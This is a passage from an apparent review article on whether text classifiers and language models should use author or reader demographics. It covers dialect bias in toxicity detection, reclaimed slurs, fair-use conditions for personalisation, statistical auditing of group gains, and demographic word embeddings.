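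Hate speech was harder, as the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white authors fell only from 78.6 to 76.0 points, although the difference in false negative rates fell from 37.2 to 17.1 and accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.1%. In some other tests, accuracy fell as fairness improved. When detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, one of the two kinds of network lost 2.6 points of accuracy while the false positive gap between age groups fell from 13.1 to 7.6 points. The initial gaps were so large because the experimenters had created most of them. The results therefore show that removal can undo an artificial imbalance, but they are weaker evidence about data in which annotators have misjudged a dialect.

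Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) addressed that second problem in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They considered Xia's gains too small to justify trying adversarial training, so they chose a related method. It trains the main model alongside a second model that receives only the estimated dialect, which encourages the main model to learn whatever the dialect can't explain. Developers then discard the second model. The method lowered the false-positive rate on African-American English only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

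Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite tweets from African-American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in the dialect, and training on the new labels lowered false positives to 12.7%. Among tweets by people who had stated their race, the original model flagged 12.6% of those by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white people. The model trained on the new labels flagged 10.6% and 6.9%. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African-American English.

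Relabelling fits the idea of one standard quite well, because it assumes that a message deserves the same label in either dialect and the finished classifier needs no information about the author. But whoever corrects the labels has to pay attention to dialect. Sap and colleagues asked people to judge 1,351 tweets. Annotators who weren't told the dialect said that 42.5% of the tweets in African-American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions told them the dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions drew attention to the author's likely race. Someone who favours personalisation can conclude that the classifier should have the same information, but a supporter of one standard can answer that it is enough to inform the annotators once and then keep the information out of the classifier.

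### Equal treatment, stereotypes and wrong guesses

There are also moral reasons for ignoring the author, which would apply even if a personalised model were more accurate. One is that people should not lose a comment because of what others in their group write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of group A's comments and 8% of group B's are insults, and that the wording of a certain comment is ten times as common in insults as in harmless comments. A classifier that combines these facts correctly gives the comment a 58% chance of being an insult if the author belongs to A and a 47% chance if the author belongs to B. If it removes everything above 50%, it removes the comment when someone from A writes it but keeps it when someone from B does. Both estimates can be right on average, but the person from A has a reasonable complaint.

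This complaint is strong when a classifier uses a profile to predict what to expect from a kind of person, but weaker when it uses the profile to interpret the words. A language teacher and a man at work might both say "your English is very good". The same rule against insulting people applies to both, but applying it correctly requires knowing who is speaking. Equal treatment can mean giving the same label to the same words or to the same act. The stance results of Pendzel and Minkov suggest that in practice a classifier doesn't separate the two uses of a profile.

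Treating the same words the same way can also produce very different error rates between groups, as with the 46% and 9% above. Sap and colleagues judge classifiers by equality of opportunity, which in their case requires harmless tweets in each dialect to be equally likely to be flagged. A text-only classifier can fail that test badly, so a supporter of one standard still has to measure errors by group.

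Another moral objection concerns stereotyping. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, list profiling and essentialism (reducing a person to a few supposedly defining traits) among the risks of personalised language models. Their example is a system that inferred a speaker's values from single remarks and took "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence. They object that such inferences categorise people without their consent and weaken their control over how others see them.

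Supporters of personalisation can reply that a model should learn from the individual's own writing and not from their group, which is roughly what Flek recommends. That answers the objection for people who have already written a lot. But stereotyping is most likely when a user is new, because Kirk and colleagues expect a system to fall back then on similar users or on guesses from limited information.

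A program that guesses someone's background can also get it wrong, and may then remove a harmless joke or leave up a real attack. Asking users to state their traits avoids some mistakes, but it pressures people to disclose them, and a harasser could claim to belong to the group under attack. Other people fit none of the available categories. Liu and colleagues worked with two genders and two racial categories, either white and Black or white and non-white, which leaves no obvious place for someone of mixed background or someone who switches dialect between friends and work.

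The same criticism applies to adversarial training, which needs a group label for every training text. Xia and colleagues treated a tweet as African-American English if a program gave it a probability of at least 80%, and put all other tweets in one group. Their method therefore depends on profiling too. But a wrong guess about a training tweet slightly distorts a model that everyone shares, while a wrong guess in a user's profile can affect all of that user's comments. A blind classifier also needs no file on its users once it is running.

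### Words whose meaning depends on the speaker

Liu and colleagues explicitly base removal on the assumption that the right label is totally independent of the author's demographic group. This is plausible for words like "goin", but it fails for reclaimed slurs, which outsiders have long used against a group and some of its members now use among themselves as a sign of friendship or pride. Sap and colleagues note that such words can remain offensive when an outsider uses them.

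Suppose that 100 people post the same short sentence containing a slur. Of these, 70 belong to the group the slur targets and are greeting friends, and 30 are attacking the group. If nothing else in the text separates them, a classifier that ignores the author can either remove all 100 posts and silence the 70, or keep them all and leave the targets of the 30 attacks unprotected. More training data can't fix this. Adversarial training can make it worse by teaching the encoder to discard the surrounding dialect, which may be the only clue that the speaker belongs to the group.

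A classifier that has no information about the speaker may score posts as if the speaker were an outsider. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, selected 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. Members of the three communities said whether they would report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author didn't. For the first two slurs, the Perspective API's scores were closer to the answers that assumed an outsider. This was not the case for the slur against women, perhaps because it is now so widely used. If a single standard matches how people would judge an outsider, most of its mistakes affect posts by members of the group.

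But the same study weakens the case for using group membership. The annotators' agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Telling them that the author belonged to the group raised agreement about whether to report a post only from 0.15 to 0.18. Interviews suggested that personal history explained some of the differences. The 21 annotators were recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, so they don't represent their communities. Still, a rule that members may use a slur and outsiders may not would have contradicted the judgments of many of the members who took part.

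*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026), an entry to a 2026 competition, tested a profile of this kind on Italian and Spanish tweets containing terms related to LGBTQ+ people. A language model used each tweet and its author's biography to guess whether the author seemed affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. It answered yes for about 40% of the tweets, but only 19% of the Italian tweets and 15% of the Spanish ones reclaimed a term. Affiliation is therefore a poor substitute for knowing whether a tweet reclaims a term. In one of the reclaiming tweets, the biography gave only the author's profession, architect, and a Colombian city.

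Tedeschini and Fasulo used the guesses to train an extra component for their classifier. In Italian, macro-F1 was 0.88 with the component and 0.90 without it. In Spanish, it was 0.64 with the component and 0.67 without it. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The simpler classifier also read the biography, so the result suggests that labelling the author's identity adds nothing to what the author chose to write. It doesn't show that author information is useless for reclaimed slurs.

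Supporters of one standard can also argue that a classifier can take into account how a word is used without knowing who the author is. Chance and colleagues found that annotators' decisions depended on whether the slur was derogatory and whether the speaker applied it to themselves. A sentence such as "I'm proud to be one" shows both without a profile of the author. Using such cues would keep many posts from being wrongly flagged, but not a greeting between friends that contains a slur and little else.

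### Whether readers should share a standard

For models of readers, one standard means giving each text a single label, usually chosen by majority vote, that applies whoever is reading. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) object in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that the outvoted may include people who know more about the subject or have more to lose. But they also doubt that predicting each person's judgement is the solution. Personalisation can help by suiting a scientific explanation to the student's level, but it can also do harm by supporting misinformation the user already believes. They think the moral problem remains in a different form, because someone now has to decide "whether and when personalization is appropriate".

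*Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) discusses a method that trains separate hate speech models on the judgements of different groups, so that communities who are often targeted can have their own views represented. The paper gives the extreme, hypothetical example of applying the same method to white supremacists. The resulting model might predict its annotators' judgements very accurately, which would make it a success by the measures researchers use for reader models. But it would be useless for protecting the people whom hate speech targets, and would probably help to marginalise them further.

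The example shows that accuracy can't be the only test of a reader model, but it doesn't follow that all readers need the same label. A developer can exclude some judgements and still respect the differences among the rest. Someone then has to decide which judgements to exclude, and Fleisig and colleagues recommend stating that limit openly. Annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird as "bird" or "painting", but not as "cat", and a hate speech project should be just as explicit about which disagreements it accepts. People can contest a stated limit more easily than one that emerges from a vote.

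They also warn against assuming that demographic groups mark out the relevant differences. In research they review, race helped predict how people judged hate speech, but gender and education didn't. Social media habits and opinions about online toxicity helped a great deal. A reader profile built from standard demographic categories would therefore miss much of the disagreement it was meant to capture.

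A single standard still reflects the views of particular people. Fortuna and colleagues observe that if three annotators all say cats are better than dogs, their perfect agreement is evidence only of a shared taste. Kirk and colleagues see a similar problem in language models, which developers train on human ratings of their answers. In one well-known project, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the ratings. Kirk and colleagues call this implicit personalisation, because the supposedly general model is fitted to a few people whom its users never chose. They also think that explicit personalisation could benefit speakers of dialects that current models handle badly, though those speakers might have to do the unpaid work of correcting the model.

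Their proposal combines a common standard with personal choice, on three levels. The model's provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence, and nobody at the lower levels can lift that restriction. The provider, or a company that builds an application on the model, can then add rules that reflect its own values. Within those limits, users can choose whatever they like, such as a rude or sarcastic model, but not a racist one if the provider forbids that.

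Kirk and colleagues wrote in early 2023, before the large chatbots remembered their users, and designed their scheme for text that a model writes. The scheme is easy to apply to a filter for readers, who could decide how much swearing to see but not whether the service allows threats. It helps less with personalising to authors, because an author's profile affects what other people get to read. A reclaimed slur is usually legal, so the companies on the second level would decide how to treat it, and they would still have to choose between a rule about the word and a rule about who may use it.

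## The case for personalising only when every group gains

Other researchers would let a developer personalise a model only if no group gets worse predictions as a result. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) formalised this condition as two requirements, which they call fair use, in *When Personalization Harms Performance*. Their paper is about medicine, where a patient who reports HIV status or sexual practices to a screening tool expects a more accurate result. People who tell a social network their age or ethnicity would similarly expect its filter to classify their posts more accurately.

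### Rationality and envy-freeness

Let *R*(*g*, *p*) be the personalised model's error rate on texts from group *g* when the profile says that the person belongs to group *p*. Let *R*(*g*, generic) be the generic model's error rate on the same texts. The two conditions are:

Rationality: *R*(*g*, *g*) ≤ *R*(*g*, generic) for every group *g*

Envy-freeness: *R*(*g*, *g*) ≤ *R*(*g*, *p*) for every pair of groups *g* and *p*

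Rationality means that personalisation makes no group worse off. It rules out a change that raises a small group's error from 20% to 22%, however much everyone else gains. Envy-freeness means that no group would do better with another group's profile. Suppose a classifier mislabels 14% of older women's posts without a profile, 12% with the correct profile and 9% with the profile for young men. Rationality holds for older women, but envy-freeness fails because they would get fewer errors by misreporting their age and gender.

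Suriyakumar and colleagues found a case like this in a model that predicted which intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury would die. The model's error rate for men in the racial category "other" would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. The figure is rough, because the test set contained only about 400 patients from six groups.

If a model meets both conditions, people who want accurate predictions do best by reporting their group truthfully. If it doesn't, some have a reason to lie about it or withhold it, and Suriyakumar and colleagues consider it coercive to use their data anyway. They treat the conditions as a minimum, since a person may reasonably decide that a small gain isn't worth revealing private information.

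The argument about honesty depends on people wanting accuracy, but Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes want a particular answer instead. Someone filtering their own feed wants the filter to be right, but an author whose post might be removed usually wants to keep it online, whether or not it is abusive. Meeting both conditions therefore doesn't stop a harasser from claiming a false profile.

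### Why the lowest average error guarantees neither condition

Training usually looks for the model with the lowest overall error, which is a weighted average:

overall error = Σ (group *g*'s share of the texts) × *R*(*g*, *g*)

A large group's gain can outweigh a small group's loss in this sum, so training may produce a model that harms the small group. The sum also contains no term for how well a group would do with another group's profile, so nothing in training discourages envy.

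Personalisation can also harm a group when the groups are almost equal in size. Suriyakumar and colleagues constructed an example in which a model has to predict a positive or negative label for 101 people from age and sex alone.

| Group | People | Correct label | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Negative | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
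| Older women | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

The generic model can't distinguish between people, so it gives everyone the more common label, negative, and makes 50 errors. The personalised model starts with a value *b*, adds *a* if the person is young and *w* if the person is female, and predicts "positive" when the total is above zero.

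The model labels older men correctly only if *b* is negative, young men only if *b* + *a* > 0, and older women only if *b* + *w* > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2*b* + *a* + *w* > 0, so *b* + *a* + *w* is greater than −*b* and therefore positive. But *b* + *a* + *w* is the score for young women, which should be negative. No choice of numbers works for all four groups, and the total number of errors is lowest when the smallest group gets the wrong label. Personalisation cuts the errors from 50 to 24 but makes every prediction for young women wrong. They would have no errors if they used the generic model or claimed to be older men, so the personalised model violates both conditions.

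The model fails because it cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of being both young and female differs from the sum of the two separate effects. Lynn and colleagues' sarcasm detector would have the same problem if its profile contained only age and gender, because it has no copy of the word features for age and gender combined. If a word were sarcastic only when young men or older women used it, the detector would misclassify its use by at least one group.

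Adding a fourth number for young women makes all 101 predictions in the example right, with *b* = −1, *a* = 2, *w* = 2 and −4 for the combination. Training a separate model for each group would also work. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions on its training data if it does as well for each group as a model fitted to that group alone. But each added trait splits the data into smaller groups, and a model trained on a few dozen people may do badly on new people.

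### Clinical and census data

The same thing happens with real data. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on clinical records, rather than text, to detect sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The table gives errors on the 1,152 patients used for training.

| Group | Patients | Generic error | Personalised error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
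| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 points |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 points |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 points |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 points |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 points |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 points |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 point |

Error fell by one percentage point overall but rose for men under 30 and women over 60. An audit by sex or age alone would not have shown these increases, because error fell for women overall (from 28.2% to 27.0%), for men overall (from 14.8% to 14.2%) and in all three age bands.

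The losses in the table are small, about three women over 60 and one man under 30. A test on new patients is more informative, and Suriyakumar and colleagues ran one on the same dataset after evening out how common the disorder was in each group. The personalised model was wrong for 34.2% of patients, 1.0 point more than the generic model. No group did better than break even, and the worst-affected group lost 9.6 points. Separate models for each group lowered the average error to 26.2%, but their effects ranged from a gain of 21.7 points for one group to a loss of 7.8 for another.

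Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) give a larger example in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, where they used census records to predict income. They divided people into eight groups by sex, race and immigration status and tested the model on 24,720 people who weren't in the training data. Personalisation lowered the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%, but error rose for six of the eight groups, including a group of 667 non-white men whose error went from 21.6% to 24.4%. The average improved mainly because error fell by 0.4 points in one group that made up 60% of the sample.

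When a group does worse with personalisation, the developer can give it the generic model. This restores rationality without making other groups worse off, and Suriyakumar and colleagues note that the developer may then no longer need to ask that group for its data. In the kidney study, Black men and men in the category "other" both did worse with the personalised model. Using the generic model for all men would have meant asking only women about race. White men would have lost their gain, but test error would still have been about a point lower than with the personalised model for everyone, according to the paper.

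### Testing one group

An error rate measured on a sample is an estimate, so a group's apparent loss may be due to chance. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data make it implausible. Suriyakumar and colleagues give a test whose null hypothesis is that the group's gain is zero or negative, so rejecting it is evidence of a gain. In explaining the test, however, they treat rejection as evidence of harm. This makes it hard to interpret their report that the standard design significantly harmed at least one group in four of six clinical datasets. The measured gains and losses above don't depend on the test.

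Deriving the test afresh requires separating two claims. Let *G* be a group's gain from personalisation.

To show harm: assume *G* ≥ 0 and look for strong evidence that *G* < 0

To show benefit: assume *G* ≤ 0 and look for strong evidence that *G* > 0

With a small sample, tests for harm and for benefit will often find neither, which leaves the question open. A developer who tests only for harm can therefore pass by collecting very little data. Someone who wants personalisation only when every group gains should require evidence that each group benefits. If breaking even is acceptable, the developer can choose a tolerance, such as half a point, and require evidence that any loss is smaller than that.

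Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing accuracy. Both models label the same texts, and the test ignores every text that both get right or both get wrong. Let *b* be the number of texts that only the personalised model gets wrong and *c* the number that only the generic model gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, *b* and *c* should differ only by chance, and a standard measure of how surprising the difference is would be:

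*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A *z* value above 1.645 is evidence of harm at the usual 5% level. Suppose that on 1,000 texts from one group the personalised model makes 40 new errors and corrects 20 old ones. The error rate has risen by 2 points and *z* is 2.6, which is strong evidence of harm. If the model had made 200 new errors and corrected 180, the error rate would also have risen by 2 points, but *z* would be only 1.0.

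With six groups there are 6 tests for rationality and 30 for envy-freeness, one for each ordered pair of groups. A developer who searches all of them for harm will probably find some apparent harm by chance, so Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A claim that every group gains doesn't need this correction, because it requires every test to show a gain. But even when every group does gain, some tests may not detect it. If each of six independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the chance that all six do is only 26%.

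### How many texts an audit needs

The number of texts needed depends mostly on the size of the loss one wants to detect. Suppose that a group's error rises from 20% to 22%, and that the audit should have an 80% chance of noticing, using a test at the 5% level that looks only for harm. If each model labels its own sample of texts, the standard formula gives the number per model for each group:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.02² ≈ 5,100

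The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a rise of only 1 point would take about 20,000 texts per model, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

Testing both models on the same texts usually means the audit needs far fewer texts. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the texts, the audit needs only about 1,500 per group. The number increases with that share. If the models' errors were completely unrelated, the share would be 33% and the audit would again need about 5,100 texts, though both models could use the same ones.

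These are still large numbers for a small group, particularly when abuse is rare. To detect a rise from 20% to 22% in the share of abusive texts that a filter misses, the 5,100 texts must all be abusive. If 5% of a group's texts are abusive, finding that many requires collecting and labelling about 100,000 texts. By comparison, one of the test sets used by Xia and colleagues contained 49 harmless tweets in African-American English. The calculation also assumes that each text is independent evidence, but 5,100 posts by 50 people reveal much less about a group than 5,100 posts by 5,100 people.

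### The limit on auditing many groups

Even a huge sample runs out if the groups are small enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain that any group receives, and they asked when an auditor could reliably tell whether it is negative or at least some required amount ε. An auditor can go wrong by approving a model that harms a group or by rejecting one that helps them all. With *d* groups and *m* people in each, they prove that in the worst case the rates of these two mistakes satisfy:

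rate of wrong approvals + rate of wrong rejections ≥ 1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(*m*/2) / √*d*

The proof compares two situations. In one, personalisation makes no difference on average to any group. In the other, it harms one group, chosen at random, and doesn't affect the rest. The auditor doesn't know which group to check. With many small groups, some of the unharmed ones will appear harmed by chance, so the harmed group doesn't stand out. If the two situations produce nearly the same data, no test can tell them apart.

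Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the limit with a sample of 8 billion people, about the world's population, and a required gain of 1 point. Dividing these people by 18 yes-or-no traits creates 262,144 groups of about 30,500 people, and the two error rates add up to at least 13%. Adding a nineteenth trait halves the size of the groups and raises the sum to at least 97%. Tossing a coin gives 100%, so the audit would be almost worthless. With 50,000 people, a large dataset in medicine, an auditor can check at most three traits before the sum may exceed 50%.

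Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues later tightened the result in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025). They put the limit for 8 billion people at 17 traits. With more traits than that, the average of the two error rates exceeds 25% in the worst case.

Both calculations assume the noisiest possible data, in which exactly one of the two models is right about each person. Real text classifiers usually agree on most texts. If they differed on one text in ten, the limit would rise only from 17 traits to 20, because each extra trait doubles the number of groups.

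The limit applies to the number of groups in the audit, not the size of the profile. Even if a classifier reads thousands of old messages, an auditor can check whether each of six broad groups gains, provided that there are enough texts from each. The audit supports a claim about those six groups, but not a reliable one about, for example, young gay men who speak a regional dialect. Without further assumptions about the data, an auditor cannot verify that every conceivable group gains.

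### Explanations can get worse while accuracy doesn't

Fair use is usually measured by accuracy, but people may also want to know why a model made a decision. Cornelis and colleagues studied explanations that list the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. They judge a list by whether keeping only those inputs leaves the prediction much the same, and whether removing them changes it.

Cornelis and colleagues prove that personalisation can make explanations worse without affecting accuracy. In their example, a model diagnoses pneumonia perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding the patient's white blood cell count can't improve its accuracy, but the model may now rely partly on each. Removing the X-ray findings then changes the diagnosis less often, and a doctor can't tell as easily what the diagnosis rests on. They also prove that personalisation can improve explanations for one group and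 worsen them for another, even when the models with and without personalisation are both perfectly accurate for everyone.

They then tested this on hospital records by adding age and race to a model that predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care. The predictions improved for all four groups, white and non-white patients above and below 45, so rationality held, at least on these figures. But for both groups over 45, removing the inputs that the explanation ranked highest changed the prediction less than under the generic model, so the explanations were worse by that measure.

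When the model only had to predict whether a stay would exceed three days, the change in accuracy also differed by group. Overall error fell by about a quarter of a point, but it rose by 2.2 points for the 696 non-white patients under 45 in the test data. Cornelis and colleagues calculate that no test could reliably have shown whether all four groups gained at least 0.2 points, the improvement they had required.

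This evidence comes from tables of medical data, so it is unknown how often the problem affects text classifiers. But it could matter in content moderation, where an author appealing a removal can respond to a notice that points to particular words. If the decision was partly based on a summary of the author's past posts, a list of words explains it less faithfully, and the author may be unable to check the summary.

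### Audits need group labels

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and people may have good reasons not to say. Those reasons are strongest for the groups that an audit should protect, since a leaked list of gay users or members of a religious minority could endanger them. Suriyakumar and colleagues still think that developers need data on race to measure performance, even if the model doesn't use it. They recommend telling people that the data will be used only to evaluate the model, not to personalise predictions.

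Auditing a blind classifier requires the same group labels. A developer can limit the risk of collecting them by asking a sample of volunteers instead of every user, though people who volunteer may write differently from people who refuse.

Guessing people's groups avoids having to ask them, but it can make a loss look like a gain. In the earlier example, a service has 900 users in group A, who gain 4 points, and 100 in group B, who lose 2. Suppose a program guesses the group correctly for 88% of people, as often as the face-analysis program used by Huang and colleagues matched human judgements of race. It correctly assigns 88 members of B to group B, but also puts 108 members of A there. The average gain in this mixed group is (88 × −2 + 108 × 4) / 196, or 1.3 points, so B would appear to benefit in the audit.

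European law gives special protection to data on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, so auditing by ethnicity is legally harder than auditing by age or gender. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary comment moderation, so a platform would normally need another legal basis, such as users' explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems.

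### When no group loses but the gap widens

Another objection is that fair use permits growing inequality. In the sleep apnoea data, the error rate fell by 0.2 points for men between 30 and 60 and by 2.8 points for men over 60. The older men already had the lower error rate, so the gap between the two groups grew from 4.4 points to 7.0.

Defenders reply that developers can make performance equal by making the model worse for the group it serves best, which helps nobody. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on the use. They consider equal performance appropriate for lending and hiring. In medicine, where the main duties are to help patients and not harm them, they would rather give each group the best predictions available.

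Text classifiers fall on both sides of this distinction. A filter that hides insults from its own user resembles a medical tool, because one reader loses nothing when another reader's filter improves. Moderating authors is more like hiring, because people on a platform compete for attention. If one group's harmless comments disappear more often, its members have less influence on the discussion. A small improvement for that group may not make up for a much larger improvement for everyone else.

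A personalised filter can satisfy rationality even if it makes more errors of one kind for a group. If it misses 3 fewer of the group's insults per 100 comments but flags 2 more harmless comments, the group's total error falls and the filter passes, although the group loses more legitimate comments than before. The proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues also applies to false positives and false negatives, so a developer can require that neither rate rises in any group. This standard is harder to meet and requires more tests.

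Finally, the comparison depends on the quality of the generic model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that developers train both models in good faith, and they note that their measure can't detect a group for which both work badly. If a generic filter wrongly flags 46% of the harmless tweets in a dialect, a personalised filter that wrongly flags 44% passes the test. A developer could even make personalisation look better by neglecting the generic model. An audit should therefore report each group's gain and its error rate under both models, and compare the personalised model with the best generic model available.

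## Which writers gain when the model knows who wrote the text

The fair-use conditions depend on each group's gain, but most studies of author profiles report only an average. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) provides one of the more detailed breakdowns. The researchers gave a language model the age group, gender, location and religion of Reddit users and measured how well it predicted each group's writing. They tested word prediction rather than text classification, but most classifiers now start from a language model, and one that predicts a group's writing badly probably interprets it less well too.

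### What perplexity measures

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*-th word after reading the words before it. If the two words of a short text get probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every word a probability of 1 would score 1.

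Some people's writing is harder to predict. Perplexity may be higher on texts from a group that discusses many subjects than on texts from one that mostly repeats familiar jokes, even if the model suits both groups equally well. A difference in perplexity between groups is therefore weak evidence of unfairness. The change in each group's perplexity after adding an author profile is more informative, because the texts stay the same.

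### Separate word meanings for each trait

Welch and colleagues searched Reddit comments for statements such as "I am a Muslim" or "I live in" followed by a place. They found at least two of four traits (age, gender, location and religion) for 61,627 users, and all four for only 354. When they checked 100 users by hand, the labels matched their own reading for 96% of ages, 94% of genders and locations, and 78% of religions.

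Hovy's earlier method trained separate word embeddings on women's and men's reviews. Welch and colleagues instead learned a general embedding for each word and an adjustment for each group:

embedding of word *w* in group *g* = general embedding of *w* + adjustment of *w* for *g*

All posts contribute to the general embedding, so the model doesn't have to learn every word from scratch for a group with few posts. The adjustments capture differences in how groups use words. For users over 30, the words closest to "health" include "care", "reform" and "insurance", while for younger users they include "regen" and "mana", which come from video games.

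The language model received five embeddings of 100 numbers for each word, one general and one for each of the four traits. It treated "unknown" as a further value of each trait, so it could handle users who had stated only some of their traits. Overall perplexity in the larger set fell from 116.0 with general embeddings to 107.7 with all four traits. A simpler version, which made the same adjustment to every word for a given group, scored 116.7, so knowing the group helped only when the model could learn how that group used particular words.

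### Gains in each group

The table gives the perplexity without and with the four traits for some of the groups.

| Group | Larger set | Gain | 354 users with all traits known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 107.1 → 103.6 | 3.5 | 110.6 → 108.0 | 2.6 |
| Older | 115.1 → 111.1 | 4.0 | 114.0 → 112.0 | 2.0 |
| Women | 100.9 → 97.8 | 3.1 | 102.7 → 100.4 | 2.3 |
| Men | 113.5 → 109.2 | 4.3 | 115.2 → 112.6 | 2.6 |
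| US | 108.5 → 105.7 | 2.8 | 108.1 → 105.1 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 109.3 → 108.6 | 0.7 | 145.3 → 145.4 | −0.1 |
| Atheist | 106.4 → 103.2 | 3.2 | 112.7 → 109.9 | 2.8 |
| Christian | 116.5 → 111.9 | 4.6 | 108.5 → 105.9 | 2.6 |
| Muslim | 112.7 → 108.5 | 4.2 | 109.5 → 108.4 | 1.1 |
| Hindu | 122.4 → 115.6 | 6.8 | 158.1 → 159.5 | −1.4 |

In the larger set, every group improved. US users gained four times as much as Asian users, so the gap between them widened from 0.8 to 2.9 points. But the gap between men and women narrowed from 12.6 to 11.4 points, and the gap between Hindus and atheists narrowed from 16.0 to 12.4.

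Among the 354 users, the model did slightly worse for Hindu and Asian users with the traits than without them, and the figure for British users stayed at 96.9. Welch and colleagues' claim that the method improved performance for all groups, including minorities, is true only of the larger set.

None of the group figures has a margin of error, and some must rest on very few people. Hindu users had the largest gain in the table in one set and the largest loss in the other, which looks like chance. Many of the Hindu users probably also count as Asian, in which case the losses for the two groups come partly from the same people. In the larger set, location was unknown for 83% of users, so most of the 10,000 test posts give no information about users in the US or Asia.

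The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Overall perplexity without traits can't be 116.0 if every age group, including users of unknown age, scored 115.1 or lower. The breakdown probably comes from a different run of the model, which would explain why most groups improved by 3 or 4 points when the reported overall improvement is 8.

If the small gain for Asian users is real, the way users were grouped may explain it. India had so few users in the data that Welch and colleagues merged it with the rest of Asia and used one adjustment for the whole continent. A second test, on word associations, separated India from the US. People wrote down the first word that came to mind after a prompt such as "cat". The test then compared each group's answers with the word closest to the prompt in the embeddings. Embeddings adjusted for age and gender matched the answers of older American men better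 than general embeddings did (a score of 0.239 against 0.223, where 1 would be a perfect match). For young Indian men, the general embeddings were slightly better (0.178 against 0.175). Adding location lowered the score for all eight groups in the test.

Welch and colleagues acknowledge that using demographic traits could accentuate bias and say that this still needs study.

### Group traits and personal histories

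When someone has a long posting history, a model can learn an adjustment for that person instead of their group. Welch and colleagues tried this on 100 Reddit users who had written an average of 3.2 million words and punctuation marks each. Perplexity was 63.94 with general embeddings, 61.69 with personal adjustments and 61.80 with adjustments for the four demographic traits. Despite using millions of words per user, the personal adjustments did only slightly better than the demographic ones, perhaps because each group adjustment could draw on even more text.

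A companion study, *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020), looked at the 100 most active users in its data, each of whom had written at least 49,000 posts. Personal embeddings lowered perplexity from 65.5 to 62.4. Doubling the size of the general embeddings, without any personal information, lowered it to 64.2, so a larger model could account for about two fifths of the gain. The study suggests that personal embeddings could particularly help people whose style is unusual. But all of these users were unusually prolific, and the method has little to offer someone who has posted ten times.

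Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, found a way to use histories without storing separate embeddings for every user. Their model, HaRT, is a version of GPT-2 that reads a person's posts in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). It carries a list of numbers called the user state from each block to the next:

*U*ᵢ = tanh(*A* × *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* × *H*ᵢ)

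*U*ᵢ₋₁ is the state before block *i*, *H*ᵢ is the model's internal summary of that block, and *A* and *B* are weights the model learns in training. The function tanh keeps every number in the state between −1 and 1. The updated state enters an early layer of the model when it reads the next block, where it influences how much the earlier words affect the model's interpretation of each word. HaRT therefore interprets the same sentence differently depending on what the person wrote earlier.

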